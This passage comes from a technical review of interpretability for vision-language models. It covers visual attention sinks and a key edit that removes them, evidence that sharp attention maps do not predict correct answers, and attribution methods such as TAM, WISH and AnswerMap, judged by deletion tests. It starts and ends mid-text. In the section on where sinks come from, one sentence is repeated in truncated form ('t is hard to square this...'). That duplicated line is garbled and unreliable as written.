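and it lies outside the box. A V* image becomes about 3,300 tokens in the Qwen3-VL models, so a sink there holds at least 3% of the image attention by itself. The text sink is the text token that receives the most attention from the question. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the set of visual sinks in the late layers stayed almost the same.

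They then compared keys, the vectors that determine how much attention a token attracts. Let k be an image token's key, k* the text sink's key and m the mean of all the image keys. The centred cosine is

c = (k − m)·(k* − m) / ( ‖k − m‖ ‖k* − m‖ )

averaged over the layer's key-value heads. Subtracting m removes whatever the image keys have in common. A value near 1 means that the token's key differs from the average image key in the same direction as the text sink's key does.

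The next table compares this measure with five other ways of detecting sinks. Each is scored by AUC, the percent chance that it ranks a randomly chosen sink above a randomly chosen non-sink, so 50 is no better than guessing. The table covers the seven models in which sinks hold more than 15% of the image attention at their strongest layer.

| Detector | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC in any model |
|---|---|---|
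| Large residual-stream vector | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Small value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Small key vector | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Similar attention scores from every question token | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Cosine with text sink's key, not centred | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Centred cosine | 99.9 | 99.0 |

The first row is a proxy for the massive activations that Kang and colleagues used. It identifies sinks in the models built on Qwen3 and in Pixtral, but not reliably in the Gemma-4 family, so massive activations seem to be only one way for a token to become a sink. Even with an AUC of 99, many of the top-ranked tokens may not be sinks, because sinks are a handful of tokens among thousands. The tokens with the highest centred cosine were almost exactly the sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 7% of them were sinks in Gemma-4-E2B.

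Two interventions on four of the models suggest that the key direction causes the attention. Removing the text-sink direction from the sinks' keys cut their share of image attention to zero, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The exception was Pixtral, whose image keys all point somewhat away from the text sink. Its sinks vanished only when Zhang and colleagues set their keys' component along that direction to the typical image value instead of zero. In the second intervention, giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key made them absorb 91% to 97% of the image attention. These experiments used only 20 images per model, but the effects are very large.

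### Removing the sinks

The same finding gives a way to clean the map. At every layer, the key edit picks out the image tokens whose centred cosine exceeds 0.5. With u for the direction of the text sink's key, scaled to length 1, it changes each of these keys to

k − ( k·u − median(k·u) ) u

where the median is taken over all the image keys. The token keeps the rest of its key and all of its value vector, so its content is still available, but it no longer attracts attention by resembling the text sink. If more than 2% of a layer's image tokens pass the threshold, the edit leaves that layer alone.

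The table gives the sinks' share of image attention at each model's strongest layer, followed by the effect of the edit. "Peak on object" is how often the most-attended image token fell inside the box. The output shift is the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities for the first answer token moved (0 means no change).

| Model | Sinks' share (%) | Peak on object, before → after (%) | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Output shift (nats) |
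|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 28 → 23 | 68 → 61 | 0.039 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 | 0.001 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | 60 → 59 | 64 → 61 | 0.002 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2 | 59 (no edit needed) | 70 → 71 | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 76 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63 | 1 → 0 | 68 → 65 | 0.531 |
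| Gemma-4-E4B | 66 | 0 → 0 | 44 → 44 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 81 | 0 → 0 | 39 → 36 | 0.132 |

In the first row, the peak of Qwen3-VL-8B's raw attention map is never on the right object, although the model answered 73% of the questions correctly. After the edit, the peak is on the object in almost half the images, and accuracy is unchanged. The object gained no attention, and became the peak only because the sinks no longer outranked it. The freed attention went back to the text sink, which is what the title means by "borrowed". The text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points in the four non-Gemma models with strong sinks.

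The answers hardly change because the sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and point in much the same direction as the text sink's. In these four models, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the image attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention step's output.

Applying the edit everywhere can hurt small models. The two smallest had few real sinks, and the edit affected ordinary tokens instead, which lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by seven points. Limiting the edit to the upper three-quarters of that model's layers removed nearly all of the loss.

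Blanking every token above the threshold is simpler than editing the keys but works much less well. In InternVL3.5-8B, the map peaked on the object in 18% of images after blanking, against 66% after the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, 85% of the tokens above the threshold were on the object, so blanking erased what the map was supposed to show. Choosing the layer carefully helps more. Qwen3-VL-8B's unedited map peaked on the object in 80% of images at its best layer, around the middle of the network, and in none at the layer where the sinks were strongest.

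Sinks therefore mislead mainly the people and programs that read the map from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues used attention to choose which area of the image to enlarge when a model became uncertain. With Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, crops from the raw map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for crops from the cleaned map.

Gemma-4 is the exception. Most of its layers use a sliding window, so a token can attend only to a limited stretch of the text and image before it. The question usually comes too far after the text sink to attend to it, so image tokens act as sinks instead. Unlike the other models' sinks, these have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate what their layers pass on, so removing them changes the output. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The image's share of the question's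 attention in the sliding-window layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and most of the difference went to the text before the image. Shrinking the image also removes detail, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the window, but the result is what the explanation predicts.

### Where sinks come from, and whether they carry meaning

Zhang and colleagues trace sinks to the language backbone. Their best evidence is a comparison of two models that share a vision encoder. Sinks hold 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B, whose backbone is Qwen2.5, and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, whose backbone is Qwen3. The two models probably differ in training as well, so the backbone may not account for the whole difference.

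Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, argue that some sinks begin in the encoder. They followed high-norm patches like those Darcet and colleagues had described, typically three to five per image, from the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B's backbone. Each received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 1.27% for a sink that arose in the backbone and 0.15% for an ordinary image token. The encoder's sinks also had extreme values in different entries of the residual stream (982, 2494 and 3263) from the backbone's sinks.

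These sinks from the encoder appear to carry meaning. Luo and colleagues ran isolated image tokens from 300 photographs of cats through the backbone and read them out as words. The sinks produced cat-related words far more often than other tokens did. Using only the sinks as visual input worked well for questions about simple scenes as a whole, while removing them helped with questions about details in crowded images. These results fit the earlier finding that high-norm patches store information about the whole image.

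It also doesn't necessarily contradict the masking test by Kang and colleagues, who selected sinks by entries 1415 and 2533 and so would mostly have left the encoder's sinks in place. Luo and colleagues may not be describing the same thing as Zhang and colleagues either. Attention of seven or eight times the ordinary level is far below 100 times the uniform share, although averages can hide much higher values at particular layers. "Sink" seems to cover at least two kinds of token, so whether sinks are found to be empty or meaningful depends on which kind the researchers selected.

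Papers disagree more directly about whether the encoder's sinks attract the backbone's attention at all. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the backbone gives them little attention. It finds that the tokens that become sinks in the backbone are instead a small, consistent set whose vectors are already nearly identical across images when they enter it. This is hard to reconcile with the attention figures from Luo and colleagues, and neither paper resolves the disagreement.

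t is hard to square this with the attention figures from Luo and colleagues, and neither paper settles the matter.

A third possible explanation is rotary position encoding, which many language models use to mark word order and which tends to make attention weaken with distance. Zhang and colleagues mention it but don't test it directly. But the Gemma-4 result shows that which tokens a token can attend to affects where sinks form.

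### Redistributing the attention

Kang and colleagues treat the attention on sinks as a surplus that the model could put to better use. Their method selects heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image and most of that to tokens other than sinks. In those heads, it moves 60% of the attention on every sink to the image tokens that are not sinks, in proportion to the attention they already receive.

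This improved all six LMMs tested, mostly by small amounts. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA and from 50.0% to 53.7% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users. Applying the method to every head instead of the selected ones reduced scores to zero because the model could no longer answer, so some heads evidently depend on having a sink.

Zhang and colleagues tried redistributing attention in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention on the object rose by a factor of two to three, but accuracy stayed flat. Kang and colleagues' earlier gains may not have carried over because these models are newer, or because the two methods take attention from different sources. Kang and colleagues also took weight from text sinks, which increases total attention on the image, whereas Zhang and colleagues only moved weight between image tokens. If the second explanation is right,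 the earlier gains came from giving the image more attention overall, and are weak evidence on whether visual sinks were limiting the models' accuracy.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

People often take a tight bright patch on the relevant object in an attention map as a sign that they can trust the answer. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this assumption with LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged each layer's attention over heads and answer tokens and measured its sharpness in two ways. One was the entropy of the map, which is low when a few patches hold most of the attention. The other was the number of separate regions left after keeping only the top 30% of the attention, minus one, so that a single focus scores 0.

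They pooled 3,090 questions: 1,000 yes-or-no questions from the POPE benchmark about whether an object is present, 90 open-ended ones, and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations. The correlation between the number of extra regions and a correct answer was 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.036. For entropy, it was −0.012. Even at the ends of both confidence intervals, sharpness would explain only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

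Pooling different kinds of question can't fully explain this result, because sharpness was also no better than chance at predicting correctness on POPE alone, in each of the three models. The pooled figure could still hide opposite effects in different kinds of question, and Mann and colleagues did find cases with opposite patterns. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures they examined, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct cases it was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

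The study's maps, however, are raw averages with no step to remove sinks, so a map with one dominant sink in an empty corner would count as sharp. The study shows that the sharpness of an ordinary attention map is useless as a measure of trust, but it leaves open whether a cleaned map from well-chosen heads would do better.

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, which they take as evidence that attention is causally necessary. They don't report the comparison used in deletion tests, masking a random 30% of patches, so part of the loss may come simply from hiding that much of the image.

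The two results are compatible because a model can need the patches it attends to and still misinterpret them. Suppose a model's attention falls on the right object in all of 100 questions, but it gets 30 wrong because later layers misinterpret the information from the object's patches. Masking the object would ruin many of the 70 correct answers, so the attended patches are necessary. But the maps for the correct and incorrect answers would look alike, so nobody could use their sharpness to judge which answers are correct.

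One of their examples fits this description. PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention had a single tight focus on the dog, with entropy in the lowest 15% of the dataset, but it answered "No" even though the collar was clearly visible. The example also appears in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), but that paper is by largely the same team and has the same main figures, so it doesn't count as a replication.

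Attention does contain some information about correctness, but nobody could see it on a heatmap. A small neural network trained on LLaVA's maps from all 32 layers, 18,432 numbers per question, predicted whether the model's answers on POPE were correct with an AUC of 0.725. A probe on the residual stream at the best layer reached 0.956. The same kind of probe reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma, and across four benchmarks it beat the model's own output probability in 7 of 12 comparisons. Sampling ten answers and checking how often they agreed gave an AUC of 0.78 to 0.81 on POPE, but takes ten times the compute.

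Mann and colleagues then looked for neurons responsible for the probe's success. Zeroing the five most predictive ones in LLaVA's layer 31 lowered accuracy by 2 points, which is only four of the 200 answers, while zeroing five random ones had no effect. Zeroing about half of a layer's entries in PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, so in those models the information must be spread widely or available from other layers.

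### Attention on the evidence in wrong answers

Sharpness doesn't measure where the attention falls. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined location using VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. They compared attention inside and outside the boxes at every layer, separately for correct and incorrect answers. In several LMM families, the deeper layers gave much more attention to the evidence even when the answer was wrong. This agrees with the relative attention results on TextVQA.

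The accuracy of an attention map depends heavily on which layers it includes. Liu and colleagues used about 100 annotated examples to score each layer by how reliably evidence patches received more attention than other patches, and kept the best 10% of layers. For the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, maps from these layers had AUCs of 79 to 85, compared with 57 to 69 for an average over all layers.

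Liu and colleagues also looked for patches whose attention was more than ten times that of every neighbour, and replaced each one's attention value with the average of its neighbours' values. Without this step, accuracy in their ablation test fell by 2.5 points. They attribute these isolated peaks to patches that superficially resemble the evidence, but at least some of the peaks are probably attention sinks.

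Next, they used the cleaned map to darken the rest of the image and asked the question again. If e is a patch's smoothed attention score, from 0 to 1, each pixel is multiplied by

0.5 + 0.5e

so the evidence keeps its brightness and the least-attended areas lose half of theirs. Across eight models and four datasets of questions about text in documents and photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.7 points on average. Simply instructing the models to attend to the visual evidence changed it by less than 1 point in either direction.

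The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is weak evidence for the paper's thesis because the attention map came from a different model. Because of memory problems, Liu and colleagues used attention from Qwen2.5-VL to highlight the images for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5. The four models that used their own attention gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. A rival method that picks regions with a variant of Grad-CAM gained 4.4 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 4.9 for Liu and colleagues' method, so attention isn't the only usable guide.

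Attention in the right place doesn't show that a model saw what is there, since the encoder may not have captured the details. But darkening the background, unlike enlarging a crop, adds no detail to the evidence, so for the questions it fixed, the original image must already have contained enough for a correct answer. Darkening fixed a minority of the failures, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 73.4% to 78.4% and removing a little under a fifth of its errors.

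## Masking the image and tracing single words

An attention map shows where a model's heads drew information from. To find out whether a region mattered, a researcher can hide it and run the model again. This method, called occlusion, works on an LMM much as it does on a classifier, except that the researcher measures the probability of the original answer instead of a label's score. RISE, a later variant, hides many random parts of the image at once and rates each pixel by the model's average score when that pixel was visible. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports that a single RISE map takes 4,000 to 8,000 masked images.

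Masking can also check a map produced by another method. In a deletion test, the researcher removes the region that scores highest on the map, then compares the effect with removing a random region of the same size. The random region serves as a baseline, since hiding any eighth of a picture will change some answers.

Generated text adds a complication. After masking, an LMM may write a different sentence, and the word under study may not appear in it at all. Researchers can get around this by feeding the original words back to the model and measuring the probability of the same word in the same position:

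δ = log p(word | image, earlier words) − log p(word | masked image, earlier words)

If masking lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.6 to 0.15, δ is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

### Projecting the image onto a word

To score a word, a language model's output layer normally multiplies that word's weights by the vector at the last text position. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TAM, which multiplies the word's weights by the image tokens' vectors instead. This is a form of the logit lens, which applies the output layer to vectors that the model would not normally decode into words. TAM needs only one run of the model to make a map for every word in an answer.

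1. For a word t with output weights w, give each image token j the score A(j) = max(0, v_j · w), where v_j is the token's vector in the final layer.
2. Make the same kind of map for every earlier word in the prompt and the answer. Average these into a context map E, giving more weight to earlier words whose own vectors score highly for the current word. Earlier copies of the same word get no weight.
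3. Subtract sE from A, choosing the number s that leaves the smallest squared remainder.
4. Smooth the result by sorting the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and averaging them with the most weight on the middle ones. Then set negative values to zero.

The subtraction is meant to remove the influence of earlier words on later maps. In one caption, the map for "fork" before subtraction also highlighted the plate, which the model had just mentioned. Suppose the map for "fork" gives 0.6 to a patch on the plate and 0.8 to a patch on the fork, while the context map gives them 1.0 and 0.2. Then s = (0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (1.0² + 0.2²) = 0.73. Subtracting s times the context map leaves −0.13 on the plate, which becomes 0, and 0.65 on the fork.

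Li and colleagues call this step "estimated causal inference", but they don't change anything in the model or its input, so the estimate is based on correlations. The step also treats whatever a word's map shares with earlier maps as interference. In "a dog chasing a ball", the dog is part of the evidence for "chasing", and the subtraction would remove some of that evidence.

On COCO captions written by Qwen2-VL-2B, the full method raised the IoU for object words from 21.2% to 27.4%, compared with 8.2% for attention maps. A second score, which counts every patch highlighted for function words such as "is" and "the" as a mistake, rose from 51.9% to 68.4%. Both scores measure plausibility. Li and colleagues chose not to test faithfulness because masking the image makes the model write inconsistent text. However, holding the text fixed, as in the formula for δ, largely solves that problem.

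In a successor to TAM, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) average the maps from several transformed copies of the image, so that the result depends less on where the patch boundaries fall. They also subtract a context map, but they give the most weight to the earlier words *least* related to the current one, because related words may share real evidence with it. This is close to the opposite of TAM's rule, yet the combined score for object and function words still rose from 39.1 to 44.5 on the same model and dataset. Some of the gain must come from the averaging, but we evidently can't tell from a better score which account of interference is right.

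Other researchers already use TAM to diagnose errors. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) compares TAM with attention maps and describes answers in which attention was on the right region but the text gave the wrong attribute. This use assumes that TAM is faithful, which only a masking test could support.

### Choosing heads by their effect on the word

*WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) builds the map only from attention heads that affect the word in question. The ideal way to measure a head's effect is attention knockout, which blocks that head's attention to the image and records how far the word's score falls. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this would take 1,024 extra computations per word, so WISH estimates all of the effects from gradients instead.

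Let A_j be the attention that a head gives to token j when the model is about to write the word. Let G_j be the gradient, or how fast the word's score would rise with more attention on j. WISH reads this score at the head's own layer with the logit lens. The average gradient, weighted by attention and taken over text and image tokens alike, is Ḡ = Σ A_k G_k. Each image token then contributes

C_j = A_j (G_j − Ḡ)

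and the head's score is

s = Σ C_j / (1 − Σ A_j)

where both sums run over the image tokens with a positive C_j. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so attention blocked from one token moves to the others. Subtracting Ḡ and dividing by the remaining share account for this.

If a head gives 0.5 of its attention to a patch with gradient 4, 0.1 to a patch with gradient 1, and 0.4 to text with gradient 0, the average gradient is 2.1. The first patch contributes 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 and the second contributes −0.11, so the head's score is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Blocking the first patch directly gives the same result if the gradients stay constant. The remaining weights grow to 0.2 and 0.8, so the average falls by 1.9, from 2.1 to 0.2.

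The map then takes three more steps.

1. Sort the heads by score and keep those above the knee, the point where the steep part of the curve turns into a long flat tail. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, this kept 71 of the 1,024 heads.
2. For each of these heads, map the positive gradients, max(0, G_j), and replace each value with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood.
3. Combine the heads' maps with a weighted median in which higher-ranked heads count for more, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

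The maps show gradients instead of attention weights. This reduces the effect of visual attention sinks, because a sink with a short value vector has a small gradient.

For the median word, the rank correlation between the gradient estimate and real knockouts was at least 0.999 in each of the six LMMs tested. This only shows that the estimate is good for one head at its own layer, so Wahba and colleagues also blocked all of the selected heads together and measured the final output. The word's log-probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 nats on PASCAL VOC and by 0.53 to 1.75 nats on COCO, depending on the model. A drop of 1.75 nats cuts a probability to about a sixth. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04 nats.

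They also chose heads in other ways, including two that used hand-drawn object masks. One picked the heads whose attention fell most on the object, and the other picked those whose gradient maps matched it best. Averaged over the models, neither set of heads had more than 37% of the effect of WISH's heads. A head can therefore locate an object well but contribute little to the choice of word. This may be true of Kang and colleagues' localization heads, which they checked against object masks but did not intervene on.

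*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) seems to point the other way. It scores heads by how much attention output tokens give to the target region, and finds that masking the top-scoring heads damages grounding on RefCOCO more than masking random heads or the specialized heads from earlier work. But the tasks are different, and a head that attends to the object may be essential for locating it but much less important for naming it in a caption.

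WISH beat both TAM and DEX-AR, an earlier method that combines gradient maps from all heads, in 40 of 48 comparisons. These covered deletion tests and the reverse test of restoring the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image. Choosing the heads clearly improved the deletion score. Averaged over the six models on PASCAL VOC, it was 2.21 with the selected heads, 1.76 with every head that had a positive score and 1.05 with random heads.

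The advantage was smaller for short answers to questions. On the VQAv2 dataset, the deletion scores for GLM-4.6V were 1.32 with plain Grad-CAM and 1.11 with WISH. For LLaVA-OneVision-2, they were 0.71 with ordinary attention and 0.70 with WISH. A short answer is often a single word that depends on one thing in the picture, so separating words from each other may matter less.

### Articles that anticipate the noun

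Wahba and colleagues found that the map for a word like "a" can highlight the object the model is about to mention, which they call look-ahead grounding. This contradicts the assumption behind TAM's function-word score that such words have no visual evidence of their own. In a caption about a woman in a green vest leading a horse, the map for the opening "A" highlights the woman, and the map for the "a" before "horse" highlights the horse. In another caption, the map for "Three" highlights the children mentioned next.

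The test used 2,984 nouns from captions that introduced at least two objects. For a noun such as "horse", the researchers masked the region highlighted for the function word before it and measured how far the probability of "horse" fell. They then subtracted the average fall in that probability when they instead masked the regions highlighted for the caption's other function words. A method that drew the same map for every word would score zero.

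WISH scored 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.62. Every other method also scored above zero, including ordinary attention at 0.34 and TAM at 0.16, so the effect doesn't depend on how WISH computes its maps. The spatial effect is modest, though, because WISH's map for a function word overlapped the upcoming object only 2.7 percentage points more than it overlapped the other objects in the caption.

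A model plausibly needs some idea of the noun at this point, because it has to choose between "a", "an" and "three". The main test measures the probability of the noun, so it shows that the article's map contains the location of the coming object, but not that the article depended on it. Wahba and colleagues also masked these regions and found that the function word itself became less likely, more so for WISH's regions than for any other method's. This second result is weaker than the first because they don't compare it with random regions.

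If they are right, some of the blank maps that TAM is rewarded for are missing real evidence.

### Showing the model one band at a time

TAM and WISH both need the model's internal vectors. AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no".

It cuts the image into K horizontal bands and K vertical bands and shows the model each band alone, with the question of whether a given thing is present in it. If z_yes and z_no are the model's scores for the two answers, the probability of "yes" is

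p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The value of the cell in row i and column j is the product of the two bands that cross there:

M(i, j) = p_row(i) × p_col(j)

Suppose the image has four rows with probabilities 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and four columns with 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1.

| | Column 1 (0.1) | Column 2 (0.2) | Column 3 (0.8) | Column 4 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
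| Row 2 (0.9) | 0.09 | 0.18 | **0.72** | 0.09 |
| Row 3 (0.2) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Row 4 (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The peak of 0.72 is where the second row crosses the third column, and eight questions were enough to fill sixteen cells.

The multiplication fails when the image contains two matching objects in different rows and columns. If one dog is in the top left cell and another is in the bottom right, the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all score 0.9. The two cells with dogs then score 0.81, but so do the top right and bottom left cells, which are empty. The band scores show which rows and columns contain a dog, but not which row goes with which column.

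Wide bands give the model context and narrow ones give precision, so the method can also combine grids by making one map from three bands each way and another from five, rescaling both and multiplying them. The two grids share no internal boundaries, so together they divide each side of the image into seven strips. The false peaks can remain, because the product of two such maps is still a row profile times a column profile.

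How well the map agreed with the model's own pointing depended heavily on band width. On a scale where chance is 0, the map scored 0.75 with two bands each way, 1.46 with six and 0.22 with forty. A band one-fortieth of the height of a photograph presumably shows too little of anything for the model to recognize it.

### Agreement and deletion

*AnswerMap* tests the maps in two ways. The agreement test prompts the model to point at the object and checks whether the map is high at that point. Its AUC is the chance that the map ranks the cell containing the point above a random cell. The deletion test greys out the map's top 8 of 64 cells and counts how many correct answers change. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The T-MM method uses gradients to trace relevance back through the network.

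| Map | Agreement, RefCOCOg (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 3 and 5 bands combined | 0.85 | 52.3 | – |
| AnswerMap, 8 bands | 0.82 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion, 8 × 8 grid | 0.65 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| T-MM | 0.66 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.38 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.46 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
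| Random | 0.49 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Two further controls show that the location in the map comes from the picture and not from the wording of the query. The AUC was exactly 0.5 when the model was given bands from a blank image, and 0.475 when the bands came from a different image.

The deletion results also measure TAM's faithfulness, which its makers did not test. Removing the regions TAM highlights changed four times as many TextVQA answers as removing random regions, but only about twice as many GQA answers.

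AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less secure. On TextVQA, the gap of 4.6 points is at most 18 of the 400 questions, and it was less than a point on each of the three other models. With Qwen3-VL-8B, deleting the region AnswerMap found changed 51.1% of answers, compared with 50.3% for the region occlusion found. The two methods find regions that affect the answer about equally, though AnswerMap agrees better with where the model points and needs a quarter as many runs.

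The agreement test is also easier to pass than it sounds. Qwen3-VL-4B's own point landed inside the correct box 94.5% of the time on RefCOCOg, so agreeing with the model's point mostly means finding the right object. Like IoU, agreement is weak evidence of what an answer depended on, and most of the evidence for that comes from the deletion test.

### Was attention a fair rival?

An AUC of 0.38 means that attention was usually lower at the model's point than elsewhere. *AnswerMap* attributes this to attention sinks. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that attention in four recent LMMs was disproportionately concentrated along the border of the image. This is another likely reason for the below-chance score, since the objects people ask about are probably more often near the middle.

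But the figure understates what attention can do. The "best" layer has a lower AUC than the last layer, so it wasn't the best by this measure, although the centre of its map followed the model's point somewhat better. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attention scored 0.63, well above chance. These were also raw maps, without the sink removal that Zhang and colleagues found very helpful for both models.

The comparison also left out properly selected heads. *AnswerMap* tested localization heads only in a version that chooses them separately for each image. Kang and colleagues had already found that version much less accurate, and here it performed no better than noise on either test. So AnswerMap clearly beats a layer's average attention, but we can't tell from these results whether it beats the best three heads. The comparison didn't include WISH, which does select heads, either.

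A tidy attention map is weak evidence of a correct answer, even when it comes only from the heads that contribute most to the output. When Mann and colleagues repeated their analysis using only those heads, the structure of the attention still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

### A different question from the original one

AnswerMap queries the model separately about each of sixteen image strips, and the map shows where the model recognizes something when asked about it directly. It uses no data from the run that produced the original answer. The TextVQA prompt is also oddly worded, because it inserts the user's query unchanged and the model has to judge whether something like "What brand is this camera?" is "present" in a strip. Relations between objects are also hard to map, because a narrow strip that shows a man may not show the dog he is standing next to.

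The method guarantees that the map relies on the image, but not that the answer it is supposed to explain does. The paper argues that reliance on the image is guaranteed because the language prior affects every strip alike and can't move the peak. But in the earlier banana example, a model that answers "yellow" from its language prior would still say "yes" to the strips containing the banana, so the map would highlight the banana anyway.

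Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" to 4,006 POPE questions about whether an object was in the image, and in 223 of these cases it wasn't. The highest value in the map, read before the model answered, separated present objects from absent ones with an AUC of 0.833. Deleting the map's region overturned 69.5% of the false claims, compared with 11.2% for a random region. Many of these errors therefore seem to have depended on a particular part of the image, perhaps one that looked like the missing object. This seems to conflict with the conclusion in *AnswerMap* that a hallucinated claim is "anchored nowhere".

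The map can also guide cropping. In a sample of 500 TextVQA questions, adding an enlarged view of the map's highest-scoring region corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers, compared with 38% for a random crop. The map-guided crop also made about 4% of the originally correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

### Redundant evidence and unnatural images

Hiding one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice, so a small effect doesn't prove that the region was irrelevant. If a bus shows its route number on the front and on the side, covering either one barely changes the output, and occlusion gives both a score near zero. Showing one band of the image at a time avoids this, because each number is enough by itself. A deletion test applied to the resulting map could still fail if the deleted cells covered only one of the two numbers.

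The model may also not need the image to answer. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens lowered scores only very slightly on a widely used hallucination benchmark. Even a perfect map would look unfaithful on questions the model can answer without the image. *AnswerMap* therefore deletes the whole image first to identify these questions. Deleting only the map's region changed 57.4% of the correct answers that had changed without the image, and 22.0% of those that had not.

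That second figure is puzzling, since the model could answer these questions without the image. Perhaps it used the image when it had one and relied on its language prior only when it didn't. Alternatively, the partly greyed image may have misled it in a way that a missing image did not. Photographs with grey squares are rare in training data, and a model might treat a square as an object or as a sign that the text is unreadable.

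The random control helps here because it puts equally strange squares into the image. It changed only 2.4% of the answers that didn't need the picture. Results on TextVQA were also nearly the same when the researchers blurred the region instead of greying it (54.0% against 53.4%), so the difference between AnswerMap and random deletion isn't an artefact of the grey fill. Neither control rules out the possibility that a square placed where the answer should be is more misleading than a square elsewhere.

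### Cases where attention passes

Some attention maps do well on deletion tests. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trains an LMM with a component that attends to parts of the image during reasoning. Masking the regions this component attended to cut accuracy on V\* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking equally many random regions cut it only to 77.7%. The effect is larger than any in the AnswerMap table, but V\* questions are about small details that a mask can remove completely, and the attention comes from a component trained to select regions.

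Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, combined the attention from every head and layer for each word of an answer about a chart and laid it over the image. They report validating the maps as causally faithful with a deletion metric. This kind of averaging did poorly in the AnswerMap comparison, but it may suit charts better than photographs, since a bar or label usually appears only once and the rest of the image can't replace it.

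*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) trains an estimator to predict, from attention, what would happen if the model lost access to a region. The estimator's input is the amount of attention each head gives to that region while the model writes a passage, which comes to 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. The method requires only that the pattern across heads carry information about the effect of masking, so neither any single head nor the average of all heads has to be faithful.

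Even within one model, the result may depend on the input. *AnswerMap* cites a study by Song and colleagues (2026), *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*, which found that attention's faithfulness varies from case to case. In one common pattern, no attended region was necessary on its own, as with the two numbers on the bus. A good benchmark average therefore doesn't show whether the map for one answer is faithful. To check, a user would have to mask the attended regions one at a time, and then in combination if no single one changed the answer.

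## Redirecting and blocking attention heads

Masking an image removes evidence from the whole model at once. Researchers can instead leave the image alone and change where particular attention heads get their information. Suppose a head attends to the dog whenever the model writes "dog". An attention map can show this pattern, but not whether the head's attention influences what the model writes. If researchers force the head to attend to a cat instead and the model writes "cat", then the head's attention can affect the answer.

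As in a deletion test, researchers also need a baseline, which they get by repeating the intervention on the same number of random heads. If forcing random heads to attend to the cat also made the model write "cat", researchers could conclude little about the heads they had chosen.

### Finding gaze heads in comic strips

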